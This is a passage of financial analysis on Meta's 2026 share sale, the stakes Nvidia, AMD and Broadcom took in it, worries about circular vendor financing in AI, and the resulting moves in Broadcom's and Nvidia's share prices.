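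In the third quarter, Meta's capital expenditure exceeded the cash its operations generated. It spent $34.9 billion, which left free cash flow at −$2.12 billion, according to Jadeja (2026) in *NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom May Invest in Meta, Their Own Biggest Customer*.

On 26 October Meta announced plans to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. It first offered $22.5 billion of common stock and $12.5 billion of preferred stock that will later convert into common stock. It planned to sell up to $60 billion of a new class of non-voting shares in stages. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion in the first offering, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could buy Meta shares* (2026). Meta then increased the common stock offering to $25 billion, at $625 a share, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Eyes Record $97.5 Billion Equity Raise to Fund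 AI Expansion* (2026).

The next day Meta said Nvidia would invest $3 billion and AMD $1 billion. *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that this leaves $1 billion for Broadcom, although Meta did not confirm that amount.

Nvidia's investment came with a wider partnership. Meta will use more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, central processors and Spectrum-X Ethernet equipment, and Nvidia will help make Meta's Muse language models faster and cheaper to run. AMD announced that Meta had adopted its 72-GPU Helios rack. Seven months after publishing the MTIA roadmap, Meta was therefore increasing its commitments to both GPU suppliers. The Ethernet purchases are slightly bad for Broadcom's switch business.

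Commentators worried more about vendor financing, in which a supplier helps a customer pay for the supplier's own products, than about MTIA. The supplier's revenue then depends partly on its own cash, so its sales can overstate independent demand. Devon Coombs, who teaches finance at Santa Clara University, told MarketWatch that investors need to know how much revenue represents "independent customer demand". Bob Lang of Explosive Options said the chip companies "have a vested interest" in their biggest customers' ability to raise money.

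In the best-known case, Nvidia agreed in 2025 to invest as much as $100 billion in OpenAI, which in turn committed to filling data centres with millions of Nvidia's chips, according to a Bloomberg article quoted in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025). The worry persisted into November 2026, when the commentary *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* (Foroohar, 2026) considered what would happen if Nvidia's vendor financing collapsed.

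Meta is a much weaker example of the problem. The suppliers' $5 billion is less than 4% of the $135 billion to $145 billion Meta expected to spend on capital expenditure in 2026. Nvidia takes in $3 billion of revenue about every three days. Meta also had $64.6 billion of revenue in the third quarter, so it could have paid for the chips without its suppliers' help, though it might have had to borrow more or accept a lower price for its shares.

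*Meta, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) says the suppliers offered to buy shares on the same terms as everyone else, and contrasts this with the discount AMD gave Meta through its February warrant. The October purchase gives Meta cash but no discount, and leaves the suppliers with shares they can sell.

The purchase makes the suppliers' risks more alike. If Meta's AI spending disappoints, Nvidia could lose orders and take a loss on its Meta shares at the same time. A loss on its $3 billion stake would hardly matter to a company worth over $4 trillion. Broadcom's $1 billion stake is proportionally larger, at 7% to 10% of the revenue it might earn from Meta's first gigawatt. The deal is probably more important as an indication of how much capital is available. Ryan Lee of the fund company Direxion told MarketWatch that the AI industry now needed more capital than was widely available.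 If he is right, a shortage of funds could reduce orders for both GPUs and MTIA chips, which would hurt Nvidia and Broadcom much more than competition between the two kinds of chip.

### Share prices in November

On 6 November Nvidia's shares were at $186.64, 0.3% above their close on the day of Meta's roadmap. Broadcom's were at $293.69, down 14% over the same period. That was 7.5% below their price just before Tan called MTIA "alive and well" in March, so they had lost all their gains from that evening's news and the Meta contract.

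| Date | Broadcom's share price | Change since previous date | Main news in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | $341.57 | | |
| 3 June | $479.23 | +40% | Contracts with Google, Anthropic and Meta; rally in chip shares |
| 5 June | About $386 | −19% | Unchanged forecast for 2027; fears of higher interest rates |
| 18 August | $380.00 | −2% | Report of Meta's September production plan |
| 14 September | $344.72 | −9% | Third-quarter results |
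| 6 November | $293.69 | −15% | Fears about circular financing; Meta's share sale |

Half of the fall from $479.23 came on 4 and 5 June. The rest came mostly after mid-August, and no single event accounts for it. The shares fell 4.6% on 19 August and 4.8% on 14 September, both in heavier trading than usual.

Broadcom's shares fell again in early October on fears about circular financing between Broadcom and Anthropic, according to *Here's Why I'm Buying Broadcom* (Sirois, 2026). Anthropic matters much more than Meta to Broadcom's near-term profit. It planned to take more than three gigawatts of TPUs in 2027, while Meta will probably receive one gigawatt of chips at most. At the earlier estimate of $1 a share per gigawatt, losing Anthropic's orders would cut expected annual earnings by about $3 a share. Broadcom traded at about 17 times expected 2027 earnings in March, so a permanent loss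 of that size would lower the share price by about $51, slightly more than its $47.88 fall between 11 March and 6 November. Investors surely didn't think the loss was certain, but even a one-in-four chance of it would explain about $13 of the decline.

Griffin also rules out weak demand as the main problem. He points to Broadcom's reliance on a few AI customers, its software accounting and very high expectations. AI chips made up 56% of revenue in the third quarter, up from 31% in fiscal 2025, so the company had become more dependent on those customers even as it grew. Revenue from everything else rose 13% from the previous quarter, from $11.4 billion to $12.9 billion. That is unusually fast for Broadcom's older businesses, and may be why some investors looked more closely at how it records software sales.

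Meta's chips can account for only a small part of the decline. News about MTIA between July and November was mostly good for Broadcom, apart from the reports about other design partners. Even losing all three planned gigawatts would cost Broadcom only about $3 a share, and nothing suggested that Meta was about to cancel them.

It would also be a mistake to treat Nvidia's unchanged price as proof that investors thought MTIA harmless. The S&P 500 gained about 14% between 11 March and late October, based on the index level in Jadeja's article, so Nvidia trailed the market by roughly that much and Broadcom by about 28 percentage points. Random daily movements add up over such a long period. If they are independent, the standard deviation of the total return grows with the square root of the number of days:

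standard deviation over *T* days ≈ daily standard deviation × √*T*

Based on the daily figures from before the announcement, the standard deviation over the 167 trading days from 12 March to 6 November is about 33% for Nvidia and 31% for Broadcom. Neither company's shortfall is statistically unusual, and an effect of a few percent from Meta's chips would be too small to detect in either.

Broadcom is due to publish its fourth-quarter results on 9 December, after the New York market closes, according to SmartArena's *Výsledky Broadcomu za štvrtý štvrťrok a fiškálny rok 2026*. Its AI revenue for the first three quarters was $35.9 billion, so it needs another $20.1 billion to reach the $56 billion that Tan forecast for the year.
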